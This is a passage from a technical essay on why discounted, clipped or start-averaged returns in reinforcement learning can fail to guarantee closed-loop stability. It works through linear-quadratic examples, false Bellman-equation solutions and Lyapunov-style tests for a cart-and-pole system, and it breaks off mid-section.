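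$$J_\pi(x) \ge J_*(x) - \eta \quad \text{for every state } x, \qquad \eta = 37\sqrt{\frac{\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\, n}}.$$

Suppose each of the cart and pole's four variables is divided into ten intervals and the resulting grid is treated as the true system. With three possible forces, there are 30,000 state-action pairs. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is at most 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 with 95% confidence takes about 22 billion samples per pair. Collecting them all at fifty samples a second would mean running the cart for about 400,000 years. The constant 37 is probably larger than necessary, but Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound of the same form for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance, so for those learners only the constant can improve.

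The state appears in the conclusion of such a guarantee only as a starting point. Han and colleagues make this complaint about finite-sample results in general, and the entry "none intrinsic" in Schoellig and colleagues' table of closed-loop guarantees is consistent with it. Some undiscounted costs do show whether a loop is stable, so Han and colleagues' claim that stability cannot be judged from the return at all is too strong in general. The claim is fair for the returns in the usual theorems, because discounting, bounded rewards and averaging over starting states each allow the loop to be unstable.

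### Discounting hides slow growth

Take a noise-free linear closed loop $x_{k+1} = F x_k$ with stage cost $\|x\|^2$. The discounted cost at step $k$ is

$$\gamma^k \|F^k x_0\|^2 = \big\|(\sqrt{\gamma}\,F)^k x_0\big\|^2.$$

So the discounted cost of this loop equals the undiscounted cost of a second loop that also shrinks the state by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$ at every step, and the second loop can be stable even when the real one is not.

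Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, turn this into an exact equivalence for the system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with stage cost $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$. Their controller is $u = -Kx$ plus Gaussian exploration noise with a fixed, positive definite covariance, so $F = A - BK$. The cost includes a bonus for random actions, which doesn't affect whether the total is finite. They prove that the expected discounted cost is finite if and only if the spectral radius of $\sqrt\gamma\,F$ is below 1, under these assumptions:

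- The noise is independent from step to step and of the start, with mean zero and finite covariance.
- $Q$ is positive semidefinite and $R$ is positive definite.
- The second-moment matrix of the starting states has full rank, so the starts cover every direction.
- At least one gain $K$ makes the scaled loop stable.
- The scaled system is detectable, which means that any motion the state cost fails to register dies out by itself after scaling.

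The last assumption does real work. If the cost is finite, some positive semidefinite $P$ satisfies $P = L + \gamma F^\top P F$, where $L = Q + K^\top R K$. For an eigenvector $v$ of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, this gives

$$(1 - \gamma|\lambda|^2)\, v^* P v = v^* L v.$$

If $\gamma|\lambda|^2 \ge 1$, the left-hand side is at most zero and the right-hand side is at least zero, so both are zero and motion along $v$ incurs no cost, which detectability rules out. Without detectability, the equivalence fails. Zhu and colleagues' example is the doubling system with $\gamma = 1/2$ and a cost that penalizes only control. A controller with $K = 0$ then has a finite cost while the state doubles at every step. The reward of 1 for each step with the pole up similarly does not depend on the cart's position.

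Even when all the assumptions hold, the real loop need only have a spectral radius below $1/\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit is 1.00504, so the state can grow by 0.5% per step, or about 150-fold in 1,000 steps, while the discounted cost stays finite. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it can grow by 5.4% per step.

For a scalar loop that multiplies $x$ by a fixed number at each step, starting from $x_0 = 1$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ and cost $x^2$:

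| Multiplier | Discounted cost | Distance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 83 | 0.000045 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 125 | 22,000 |
| 1.005 | 13,000 | $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

The cost changes smoothly as the multiplier crosses 1, the boundary between stable and unstable. Someone who saw only a cost of 125 would therefore have no reason to suspect that the state was growing without bound.

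The same limit applies to learning. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised, continuous-time version of their learning rule reduces the expected cost to its minimum exponentially fast, starting from any controller of this form with finite cost. Every controller along the way satisfies the scaled condition. The theorem does not require the real loop to be stable, so it still holds if every controller the rule produces lets the state grow slowly.

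At $\gamma = 0.99$, the range of controller gains that give a finite discounted cost is often only slightly wider than the range that gives mean-square stability. With multiplicative noise, the discounted cost is finite if the mean square grows by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$ per step. For the unreliable actuator, gains between 1.2 and 2 give mean-square stability, while gains between 1.19 and 2.01 give a finite discounted cost. A designer is unlikely to choose a gain that gives a finite cost without stability unless the cost function favors one.

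### What happens after step 1,000

Bounded rewards make late events almost worthless. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, everything from step $N$ onwards is worth at most

$$\sum_{k=N}^{\infty} \gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 1{,}000$ this is 0.0043, out of a possible 100. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes discounting as an effective planning horizon of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here is 100 steps, or two seconds for a cart at fifty steps a second. A fall after twenty seconds therefore barely lowers the discounted reward. Zurek and Chen's theorem would require about $10^{15}$ samples per pair to guarantee a loss as small as 0.0043 on the grid above.

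A fixed controller doesn't count steps, so it can't balance the pole for exactly 1,000 of them and then give up. It can, however, take a small risk at every step. Suppose that it drops the pole with probability $p$ per step, that nobody can raise a fallen pole, and that the reward is 1 while the pole is up. From upright, the value satisfies $J = 1 + \gamma(1-p)J$, so

$$J = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

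If the best controller never drops the pole, its value is 100. A controller with $p = 1/9{,}800$ has a value of 99, so it meets the guarantee with $\eta = 1$. But it eventually drops the pole with probability one, after a little over three minutes on average. On a finite grid the mean square can't diverge, but it converges to the fallen pole's squared distance from equilibrium rather than to zero.

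The guarantee is still stronger than this example may suggest, because it holds from every state, including any the system reaches later. If some controller could swing the fallen pole back up and collect 90 from there, the learned controller would have to collect at least 89. The theorem allows a small fraction of runs to keep entering states with no good way to recover, but it rules out a controller that ignores a good way to recover when one exists.

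Raising $\gamma$ lengthens the horizon but requires more data. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 1,000 times as many samples per pair for the same bound $\eta$, or ten times as many if the permitted loss grows in proportion to the largest possible return.

### Bounded rewards and clipped costs

The squared distance from the target has no upper limit, so it cannot serve as a cost in a theorem that needs rewards between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues note that general convergence results for their own type of algorithm have the same restriction, which rules out quadratic costs. The usual remedy is to clip the squared distance at a maximum $\bar c$. The reward

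$$r = 1 - \frac{\min(\|x\|^2, \bar c)}{\bar c}$$

then lies between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues clip at $\bar c = 1{,}000$ in their experiments. A state 32 units from the target and a state a million units away then have the same cost, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that in this region the cost gives the learner little information about which way to go.

Clipping changes what the cost can measure. Consider again the loop that multiplies $x$ by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. Almost every run converges to zero, so its clipped cost does too. Since the clipped cost can't exceed $\bar c$, its expectation must also tend to zero, by the dominated convergence theorem. There is a bound on the rate as well, because $\min(x^2, \bar c) \le \bar c^{\,3/4}\sqrt{|x|}$ for every $x$, and the expected square root shrinks by 3.4% per step:

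$$\mathbb{E}\min(x_k^2, \bar c) \le \bar c^{\,3/4}\, 0.966^k \sqrt{|x_0|}.$$

With $\bar c = 1{,}000$ and $x_0 = 1$, the exact values are:

| Steps | Mean square | Expected clipped cost | Share of runs at the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87 | 9.7 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4.9 billion | 0.78 | 0.04% |
| 200 | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.020 | 0.001% |

The two middle columns differ because a run that has reached a distance of a billion adds $10^{18}$ to the numerator of one average but only 1,000 to the numerator of the clipped one. Raising the clip delays the fall in the clipped cost but does not prevent it.

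Discounting does not cause this gap. By the bound above, the expected clipped costs have a finite sum over all time steps even at $\gamma = 1$, so the mean square could still diverge under a perfect guarantee on that undiscounted sum.

The exact meaning of a vanishing clipped cost is convergence in probability. For any tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}\min(\|x_k\|^2, \bar c) \le \epsilon^2 + \bar c\,\Pr(\|x_k\| > \epsilon),$$

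so convergence in probability drives the clipped cost to zero, and Markov's inequality gives the reverse. For many machines this is a respectable guarantee, but a clipped cost carries no information about the size of the improbable excursions.

### Averages over starting states

Zurek and Chen's bound holds from every state because the learner samples every state equally often. A simulator makes this possible because it can start the cart anywhere, but only if there are finitely many states. Policy-gradient methods usually maximise the average of $J_\pi(x_0)$ over some distribution of starts, and a bound on that average implies a much weaker bound for an individual start.

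If the average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, Markov's inequality limits the share of starts with a loss of $L$ or more to $\varepsilon/L$. With returns between 0 and 100, a controller can have an average loss of 1 by getting a return of 100 from 99% of starts and 0 from the other 1%. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the pole's angle and angular velocity start uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. If the two are independent, both exceed 0.04 in 1% of runs. In those runs, the pole starts out leaning and falling further the same way. A controller with a return of 0 from those starts and 100 from all others would have an average return of 99.

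Sampling makes the problem worse. Han and colleagues' algorithm uses 20 runs for each update of the controller, and 82% of such batches contain no start from a given 1% of the distribution. The average also excludes starts outside the distribution, such as a pole that leans by 0.2 radians.

A controller that fails only from initial states far from the equilibrium may still be locally mean-square stable, but its average return doesn't show how large the ball of initial states around the equilibrium that it stabilizes is.

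The failure is more serious if the starts miss a whole direction. Suppose one coordinate halves at each step and another, uncoupled from it, grows by half. If there is no noise and the second coordinate always starts at zero, every training run converges and the cost is low. But the loop is unstable from any start where the second coordinate is not zero, however close that start is to the target. The full-rank assumption in Zhu and colleagues' lemma excludes this case.

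### A stable controller that scores worse

Return does not measure stability, so an unstable controller can have a higher return than a stable one. A simple model of the cart and pole treats the pole's angle and the cart's position as two uncoupled variables, with stage cost equal to the sum of their squares.

Controller A shrinks both the angle and the cart's distance from the centre by 0.1% per step. It is stable but slow, taking 693 steps to halve an error. Controller B halves the angle at every step but lets the distance grow by 0.1% per step. After 10,000 steps, the cart would be about 22,000 times as far from the centre as it was at the start.

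Let both numbers start with mean square 1 and take $\gamma = 0.99$. The expected discounted costs are

$$\text{A:}\quad \frac{2}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.999^2} \approx 167, \qquad \text{B:}\quad \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.5^2} + \frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 1.001^2} \approx 126.$$

The unstable controller, B, has a clearly higher return. It corrects the angle within the first few steps, when the weights are largest, and the cart's drift lowers the return mostly in later steps, when the weights are small. An algorithm that compared the two controllers by return would choose B, which is the correct choice under the designer's objective.

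At $\gamma = 0.995$ the costs are 286 for A and 334 for B, so the stable controller has the lower cost. The system, the controllers and the stage cost are the same in both comparisons.

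## Can the controller that maximises reward be unstable?

The controller that maximises reward can be unstable, even if the designer knows the system exactly and the optimisation is perfect. The earlier comparison considered only controllers A and B. In the examples below, the search covers every possible controller, and the one with the highest reward is still unstable.

Let $V(x)$ be the lowest expected discounted cost that any controller can achieve from the state $x$. The best action weighs the cost of the current step against the discounted cost of continuing from the next state $x'$, which gives the Bellman equation:

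$$V(x) = \min_u \big\{ c(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(x') \big\}.$$

The action that attains the minimum is the optimal control at $x$.

### A scalar example

Take a noise-free system that grows by 20% per step if nobody acts, and make control expensive:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad c(x,u) = x^2 + 10u^2.$$

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, $V(x) = Px^2$ for some number $P > 0$. The Bellman equation becomes

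$$Px^2 = \min_u \big\{ x^2 + 10u^2 + \gamma P(1.2x + u)^2 \big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the optimal control and the closed loop:

$$u = -\frac{1.2\,\gamma P}{10 + \gamma P}\,x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \frac{12}{10 + \gamma P}\,x_k.$$

Putting this $u$ back into the Bellman equation leaves an equation for $P$ alone, called the Riccati equation:

$$P = 1 + \frac{14.4\,\gamma P}{10 + \gamma P}.$$

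At $\gamma = 0.5$ the equation for $P$ simplifies to $P^2 + 4.6P - 20 = 0$, whose positive root is $P \approx 2.729$. The optimal controller is $u \approx -0.144\,x$, and the closed loop multiplies the state by $12/11.364 \approx 1.056$ at every step. After 100 steps, the state is about 230 times as far from the target as at the start.

The optimal controller lets this happen because control adds to the cost immediately, while the cost of the growth it prevents is discounted. Suppose $x = 1$ and the push is $u = -0.2$, just enough to hold the state in place. Pushing harder by a small amount $\delta$ adds $4\delta$ to the cost of the current step. It also lowers the next state by $\delta$, which reduces later costs by only $2\gamma P\delta \approx 2.7\delta$. Pushing harder therefore raises the total cost, and pushing slightly less than is needed to hold the state lowers it.

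The multiplier equals 1 when $\gamma P = 2$. The Riccati equation then gives $P = 1 + 28.8/12 = 3.4$, so the threshold is $\gamma = 2/3.4 = 10/17 \approx 0.588$. The optimal closed loop is stable when $\gamma$ is above this threshold, and the state grows when $\gamma$ is below it.

Stable controllers also exist at $\gamma = 0.5$, and some have only a slightly higher cost than the optimal controller. From $x_0 = 1$, the optimal controller has a cost of 2.73, while $u = -0.21\,x$, which shrinks the state by 1% per step, has a cost of 2.83. The cost is 3.57 with no control and 15.4 with $u = -1.2\,x$, which brings the state to zero in one step.

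Few people train controllers with $\gamma = 0.5$, so it matters how the threshold depends on the problem. For $x_{k+1} = ax_k + u_k$ with $a > 1$ and stage cost $x^2 + Ru^2$, the same calculation shows that the optimal loop is stable exactly when

$$\gamma > \frac{R(a-1)}{1 + aR(a-1)}.$$

The right-hand side is always below $1/a$, so the condition holds for fast-growing systems when the discount factor is high. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition can fail only if $R$ exceeds $(2\gamma/(1-\gamma))^2 \approx 39{,}000$ and $a$ is close to 1.

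That weight is more plausible than it looks, because short time steps inflate it. If one unit of control moves the state by $b$ in a step, the effective weight is $R/b^2$. With fifty steps a second and $b = 0.02$, a modest $R = 16$ gives an effective weight of 40,000. A system that grows by 0.5% per step without control, or about 28% per second, then has an unstable optimal controller at $\gamma = 0.99$. However, the state grows very slowly under that controller. A finite discounted cost limits growth to a factor of $1/\sqrt\gamma$ per step, as in the equivalence of Zhu and colleagues, and growth here is far below that limit.

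Setting $\gamma = 1$ would remove the problem, but it is not always possible. Moldenhauer and colleagues point out that with additive noise the undiscounted cost is often infinite for every controller, so it cannot be used to rank them.

### Multiplicative noise

Now disturb the growth rate with noise of standard deviation 0.5:

$$x_{k+1} = (1.2 + 0.5\,z_k)\,x_k + u_k,$$

where $z_k$ has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent of the past. Guo, Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Model-free stochastic linear quadratic control for discrete-time systems*, give the Riccati equation for linear systems with both multiplicative and additive noise. Here it reads

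$$P = 1 + 0.25\,\gamma P + \frac{14.4\,\gamma P}{10 + \gamma P}.$$

The optimal control is the same function of $P$ as before. Additive noise would raise the cost by a constant without changing the controller.

At $\gamma = 0.6$ the solution is $P \approx 5.213$. Each step multiplies the mean of the closed-loop state by $12/13.128 \approx 0.914$, so the mean decays, but it multiplies the mean square by $0.914^2 + 0.25 \approx 1.086$, so the mean square diverges. From $x_0 = 1$, the mean after 50 steps is about 0.011 and the mean square is about 61.

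The system can be stabilised despite the noise. With $u = -1.2\,x$, only the noise term remains, and the mean square is multiplied by 0.25 at each step, but the controller's cost is 3.5 times the optimum. A controller with a much smaller gain, $u = -0.34\,x$, is also mean-square stable, and its cost is only 1.8% above the optimum.

| $\gamma$ | Factor without noise | Mean factor with noise | Mean-square factor with noise |
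|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.056 | 1.011 | 1.273 |
| 0.6 | 0.992 | 0.914 | 1.086 |
| 0.7 | 0.919 | 0.809 | 0.905 |
| 0.9 | 0.774 | 0.627 | 0.643 |

With noise, the mean decays once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.513, but the mean square decays only above about 0.646. The threshold for the mean is lower than the 0.588 of the noise-free system because noise increases the reward lost at any given distance from the target, so the optimal controller pushes harder. The extra push isn't enough to offset the variance that the noise adds, so the threshold for the mean square is higher than 0.588.

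The example also shows that Guo and colleagues' statement of the problem needs a lower limit on the discount factor $\gamma$. They minimise the discounted cost over mean-square stabilising gains only, and state that the gain from the Riccati equation is the solution for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, provided that a stabilising gain exists and the state is detectable from the cost. Both conditions hold here, yet at $\gamma = 0.6$ the Riccati gain does not stabilise the mean square. No stabilising gain minimises the cost, because with $u = -Kx$ the cost keeps falling as $K$ decreases towards 0.334, and at $K = 0.334$ the mean square no longer shrinks.

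### Raising the discount factor can destroy stability

In the scalar example, a larger $\gamma$ always helps. In two dimensions it may not. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study the noise-free system

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.97 & 0 \\ 3.88 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix} x_k + \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} u_k$$

with a stage cost of twice the square of the first coordinate, three times the square of the second and $5u^2$. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the standard name for this kind of problem.) The optimal closed loop is unstable for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable for every other value.

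The system is stable without any control, since its eigenvalues are −0.97 and 0.97. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the optimal controller does nothing, so the system stays stable. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the optimal controller makes it unstable, with long-run growth of about 2% per step.

Suppose the state is $(0, 1)$. A positive push $u$ lowers the second coordinate by $u$ at the next step, which improves the reward over a very short horizon, but it also raises the first coordinate by $2u$. One step later, the first coordinate feeds back into the second with a factor of 3.88, raising it by several times the original correction. At $\gamma = 0.1$ this later effect is discounted too heavily to prevent the push, and the loop is unstable. By $\gamma = 0.2$ the optimal response to the second coordinate has changed sign, and the loop is stable again.

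For values of $\gamma$ at which the optimal gain is unstable, de Brusse and colleagues looked for a stabilising gain as close to it as possible. From the initial state $(1, 1)$, the resulting cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum at every $\gamma$, and 16 other initial states gave similar results. In this example, a guarantee of coming within 0.1% of the best possible return therefore could not distinguish the stable controller from the unstable one.

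They credit *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) with an earlier unstable example and a proof that, under standard conditions, the optimal loop is stable once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for mean-square stability under additive and multiplicative noise. A common way to reach a suitable $\gamma$ is to solve a series of problems with weaker and weaker discounting, as Zhang and Jia do in continuous time. The two-dimensional example shows that increasing $\gamma$ can make the loop less stable before further increases make it more stable.

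### One equation, several solutions

So far the right $V$ was known, and the problem was the controller it implies. Many learning methods have to find $V$ by solving the Bellman equation, which can have more than one solution.

Return to the doubling system, with cheap control and no discount:

$$x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, \qquad c(x,u) = x^2 + u^2, \qquad \gamma = 1.$$

Trying $V(x) = Px^2$ again gives

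$$P = 1 + \frac{4P}{1+P}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad P^2 - 4P - 1 = 0,$$

with roots $P = 2 \pm \sqrt5$. The closed loop multiplies the state by $2/(1+P)$.

| Root $P$ | Controller | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.236 | $u = -1.618\,x$ | 0.382 |
| −0.236 | $u = +0.618\,x$ | 2.618 |

The negative root gives a controller that pushes the state away from the target faster than it would move without control. The true cost of that controller is infinite, yet $V(x) = -0.236\,x^2$ satisfies the Bellman equation at every state.

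To see how, apply the equation $N$ times along a run:

$$V(x_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k) + V(x_N).$$

If $V(x_N)$ tends to zero, $V(x_0)$ is the total cost, as it should be. With the negative root, the accumulated cost tends to infinity and $V(x_N)$ tends to minus infinity, but their sum is always $V(x_0)$. The Bellman equation compares only one step with the next, so it does not rule this out.

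*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) extends this to linear systems with $n$ state variables. The paper builds a $2n \times 2n$ matrix from the system and the cost function. In discrete time, its eigenvalues come in pairs $\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$, and under standard conditions $n$ of them lie inside the unit circle and $n$ outside. Choosing $n$ eigenvectors gives a candidate matrix $P$, and their eigenvalues become those of the closed loop. The loop is stable only when the chosen eigenvalues are the $n$ inside the unit circle.

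You and colleagues overcount the solutions when they conclude that there are at least $\binom{2n}{n}$, which would be 70 for the four variables of a cart and pole. For example, two uncoupled scalar systems with different growth rates have two roots each, which makes four combinations, but the formula gives six. Every quadratic function $x^\top Px$ corresponds to one symmetric $P$, and if the eigenvalues are all different, a symmetric $P$ requires exactly one eigenvalue from each pair. This leaves at most $2^n$ quadratic solutions, or 16 for the cart and pole. Repeated eigenvalues can add infinitely many more. Their main point still holds, because the number grows exponentially with $n$ and at most one solution is stable.

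Discounting doesn't remove the false solutions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the doubling system has closed-loop factors of 0.42 and 2.63. The textbook theorem that the discounted Bellman equation has a unique solution doesn't apply here, because these solutions are quadratic and therefore unbounded. You et al. reproduce the proof for finitely many states and actions. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to two candidate functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$, so two different functions cannot both stay unchanged. The same argument works for bounded functions on an infinite state space. It fails for two different quadratic functions because they differ by an unlimited amount far from the target, so there is no largest difference to shrink.

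### Do learning methods find the wrong solution?

That depends heavily on how the method uses the equation. Value iteration starts with a guess for $V$, evaluates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and takes the result as the next guess. For the undiscounted doubling system this means

$$P \;\leftarrow\; 1 + \frac{4P}{1+P}.$$

Starting from $P = 0$, value iteration gives 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.23, which approach the correct root. Near either root, each iteration multiplies the error by the square of the closed-loop factor. This square is 0.146 at the correct root and 6.85 at the false one, so value iteration moves away from the false root unless it starts exactly there. Even $P = -0.2$ leads to 0 and then to the same sequence. For linear systems with quadratic costs and unknown dynamics, *A Fully Data-Driven Value Iteration for Stochastic LQR* (2025) proves that value iteration converges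 exponentially from any positive semidefinite starting matrix when there is no noise. With small disturbances, it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimal solution.

Other methods minimise the squared residual, where the residual is the right-hand side of the equation minus the left-hand side. Both roots have a residual of zero, so both are minimisers. At $P = 0$ the residual is 1, and it increases with $P$. Gradient descent with small steps therefore lowers $P$ and ends at −0.236, as it does from every start between −1 and 1. Different algorithms can thus reach opposite controllers from the same equation and starting guess.

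You et al. observed this failure with a neural network. Their continuous-time system had two uncoupled coordinates, each with the correct root $1 + \sqrt2$ and the false root $1 - \sqrt2$. They trained the network on 10,000 states by minimising the squared residual until its mean was below $10^{-4}$. The network learned the false solution, up to an added constant, and its controller drove the state away from the target. The outcome depended on how they initialised the weights. They suggest that common initialisations start closer to the false solution, whose eigenvalues are smaller. The one-parameter version of their problem supports this, since gradient descent from any $P$ below 1 ends at the false root.

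Fixing the value of $V$ on a boundary does not always rule out the false solution, as You and colleagues show. Prescribing the correct value on the unit circle still admits the false solution plus a constant, because without discounting the equation depends only on differences in $V$. They prefer to design the network so that its output is a sum of squares that vanishes at the target, plus a small multiple of the squared distance to the target. The output is then positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are, which excludes the negative root. Without discounting, a positive $V$ that solves the equation exactly is also a Lyapunov function, because it falls by the stage cost as the system moves.

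They tested this on a simulated cart and pole and a simulated drone, with five random seeds each. Both the ordinary network and the positive one reached a small residual, but the ordinary network's controllers were unstable and had higher costs. This evidence is limited because the algorithm used the known equations of motion to compute both the residual and the control. The problem of choosing among solutions doesn't arise for methods that adjust the controller directly, such as policy gradients, as You and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't arise for a method whose costs are bounded and discounted, provided that its estimate of $V$ stays bounded too.

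Even a positive network with a small residual does not prove stability. If the residual can be as large as 0.01 and the stage cost is $\|x\|^2$, then within 0.1 of the target the residual can exceed the stage cost, and $V$ may rise. The state could therefore stay near the target without converging to it.

Discounting limits the remedy further. In continuous time, You and colleagues prove that at most one solution of the discounted equation gives a stable loop, and they note that with heavy discounting there may be none. The system $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ has none. Its Riccati equation has the roots 2.73 and −7.33, which give closed-loop factors of 1.056 and 1.894, both above 1. A network restricted to positive values would correctly exclude the negative root, but the controller it learned would still be unstable.

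## When does a low cost imply stability?

Discounting caused all the unstable optimal controllers in the last section. Without a discount, a finite expected cost implies mean-square stability if the cost grows at least as fast as the squared distance from the target. With a discount, a similar argument works if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the system and the cost.

### A finite total cost

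Suppose that $c(x,u) \ge a\|x\|^2$ for some $a > 0$, and that the closed loop has a finite expected undiscounted cost from every start in some ball around the target. Then

$$a \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\,c(x_k,u_k) \;<\; \infty.$$

The terms of a convergent series tend to zero, so $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \to 0$ and the loop is mean-square stable. The proof uses no property of the system, so the system can be nonlinear. The controller can also be far from optimal.

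The finite sum also implies more than the definition requires. The terms are non-negative, so $\sum_k \|x_k\|^2$ has finite expectation. It is therefore finite for almost every run, and those runs converge to the target. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run ever gets as far as $\epsilon$ from the target is at most the total expected cost divided by $a\epsilon^2$.

The theorem doesn't give a convergence rate. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) makes a related point using the loop $x_{k+1} = x_k/(1+x_k)$ for $x_k \ge 0$. From $x_0 = 1$ the state is $1/(1+k)$, which converges more slowly than any exponential, yet with a cost of $x^2$ per step the total is only $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$. Convergence is exponential if the total cost from $x$ is at most $b\|x\|^2$, because each step then removes at least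 a fraction $a/b$ of the expected remaining cost. The example doesn't meet this condition because its total cost is roughly $x$ near zero, where no multiple of $x^2$ can bound it.

A stable loop can also have an infinite cost. The slow loop with $x_k^2 = 1/(1+k)$ is globally mean-square stable, but the sum of $x_k^2$ diverges.

### The cost must register the whole state

If the cost depends only on the control, as in Zhu and colleagues' version of the doubling system, applying no control is optimal even at $\gamma = 1$, although the state then doubles at each step.

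A cost of at least $a\|x\|^2$ rules this out, but it is more than necessary. A cost on the cart's position alone also penalises velocity indirectly, since a moving cart doesn't stay at position zero. The general condition is detectability. One version requires a non-negative function $W$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\,W(x_{k+1}) - W(x_k) \;\le\; -a\|x_k\|^2 + c(x_k,u_k)$$

for every state and control. If the state is large while the cost is small, $W$ has to fall, and it can't fall forever because it is never negative. Summing over all steps gives

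$$a\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \;\le\; W(x_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\,c(x_k,u_k),$$

so the theorem still holds.

For example, add a coordinate $y_{k+1} = 0.5\,y_k + x_k$ to the doubling system and let the cost be $x^2$ alone. Then $W = 0.4\,y^2$ satisfies the condition with $a = 0.2$. The cost does not depend on $y$, but $y$ decays to zero once $x$ does. If $y$ doubled by itself instead, no $W$ would work, because with $x = u = 0$ the cost would be zero and $W$ would have to fall by ever larger amounts.

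The reward of 1 for each step with the pole up fails for a simpler reason. A cart at rest two metres from the centre with its pole balanced loses no reward by staying there, so $W$ would have to fall at every step while the state doesn't change. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Moldenhauer and colleagues point out that a quadratic $W$ exists whenever the system is detectable in the usual sense.

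Without a discount or persistent noise, the sum of the optimal cost $V$ and the function $W$ is a Lyapunov function. $V$ falls by $c$ at each step and $W$ rises by at most $c - a\|x\|^2$, so $V + W$ falls by at least $a\|x\|^2$. Benahmed and colleagues use this sum for noise-free systems whose costs change with time. This covers discounting if the stage cost includes the weight $\gamma^k$. With discounting, the sum falls partly because the weights shrink, so they need a further condition to conclude that the state converges.

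### The discounted value function as a Lyapunov function

With a discount, $V$ itself may rise. Write $x'$ for the next state. The Bellman equation along the optimal loop is $V(x) = c(x,u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}V(x')$, and rearranging it gives the expected one-step change:

$$\mathbb{E}\,V(x') - V(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)V(x) - c(x,u)}{\gamma}.$$

So $V$ falls in expectation exactly where $c > (1-\gamma)V$. The right-hand side of this inequality is an average:

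$$(1-\gamma)V(x_0) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}\,c(x_k,u_k),$$

with weights that add up to 1. $V$ therefore falls where the current cost is higher than the weighted average of current and future costs. In the loop that grew by 5.6% per step, every future cost was higher than the current one, so $V$ rose.

Now suppose that $V \le C\,c$ for some constant $C$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,V(x') \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)V(x),$$

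and the factor is below 1 whenever $\gamma > 1 - 1/C$. If also $c \ge a\|x\|^2$ and $V \le b\|x\|^2$, then $V$ lies between two multiples of the squared distance, and the optimal loop is exponentially mean-square stable. With these bounds we can take $C = b/a$.

The cost of any known controller is an upper bound on $V$, so we can find $b$ without solving the optimal control problem. In the doubling system with $c = x^2 + u^2$, the controller $u = -2x$ reaches zero in one step at a cost of $5x^2$, so $C = 5$ is large enough and the optimal controller is stable for every $\gamma$ above 0.8. For the unreliable actuator with the same $c$, the controller $u = -1.6\,x$ has a cost of $3.56\,x^2/(1-0.8) = 17.8\,x^2$, so the optimal controller is mean-square stable for every $\gamma$ above 0.944.

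For many nonlinear systems, no single $C$ works everywhere. In the loop $x' = x/(1+x)$, the total cost is at most $x^2 + x$, so the test guarantees that $V$ decreases only for $x > (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The test can also fail far from the target. If $V$ grows like $\|x\|^3$ and $c$ like $\|x\|^2$, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ it fails beyond a distance of about 100. Raising $\gamma$ extends the region where the test guarantees a decrease, both toward the target and away from it.

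This explains why Postoyan and colleagues prove semi-global practical stability for noise-free nonlinear systems. "Semi-global" means that the set of initial states can be any bounded set, and "practical" means that the state ends up in a small neighbourhood of the target but may not converge to it. A larger set or a smaller neighbourhood may require a $\gamma$ closer to 1. Under stronger assumptions, they prove stronger forms of stability. *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost* also covers bounded stage costs. Clipping does less harm in a noise-free system because there are no rare excursions whose cost clipping would understate.

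### How conservative are these tests?

For the doubling system, the test gave a threshold of 0.8 for $\gamma$. The threshold drops to 0.764 if we replace $5x^2$ with the exact undiscounted optimal cost, $4.236\,x^2$. But the formula from the last section shows that the optimal loop is stable for every $\gamma$ above 1/3.

In two dimensions the gap can be much wider. de Brusse and colleagues applied several tests to their system whose optimal loop is unstable only for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12:

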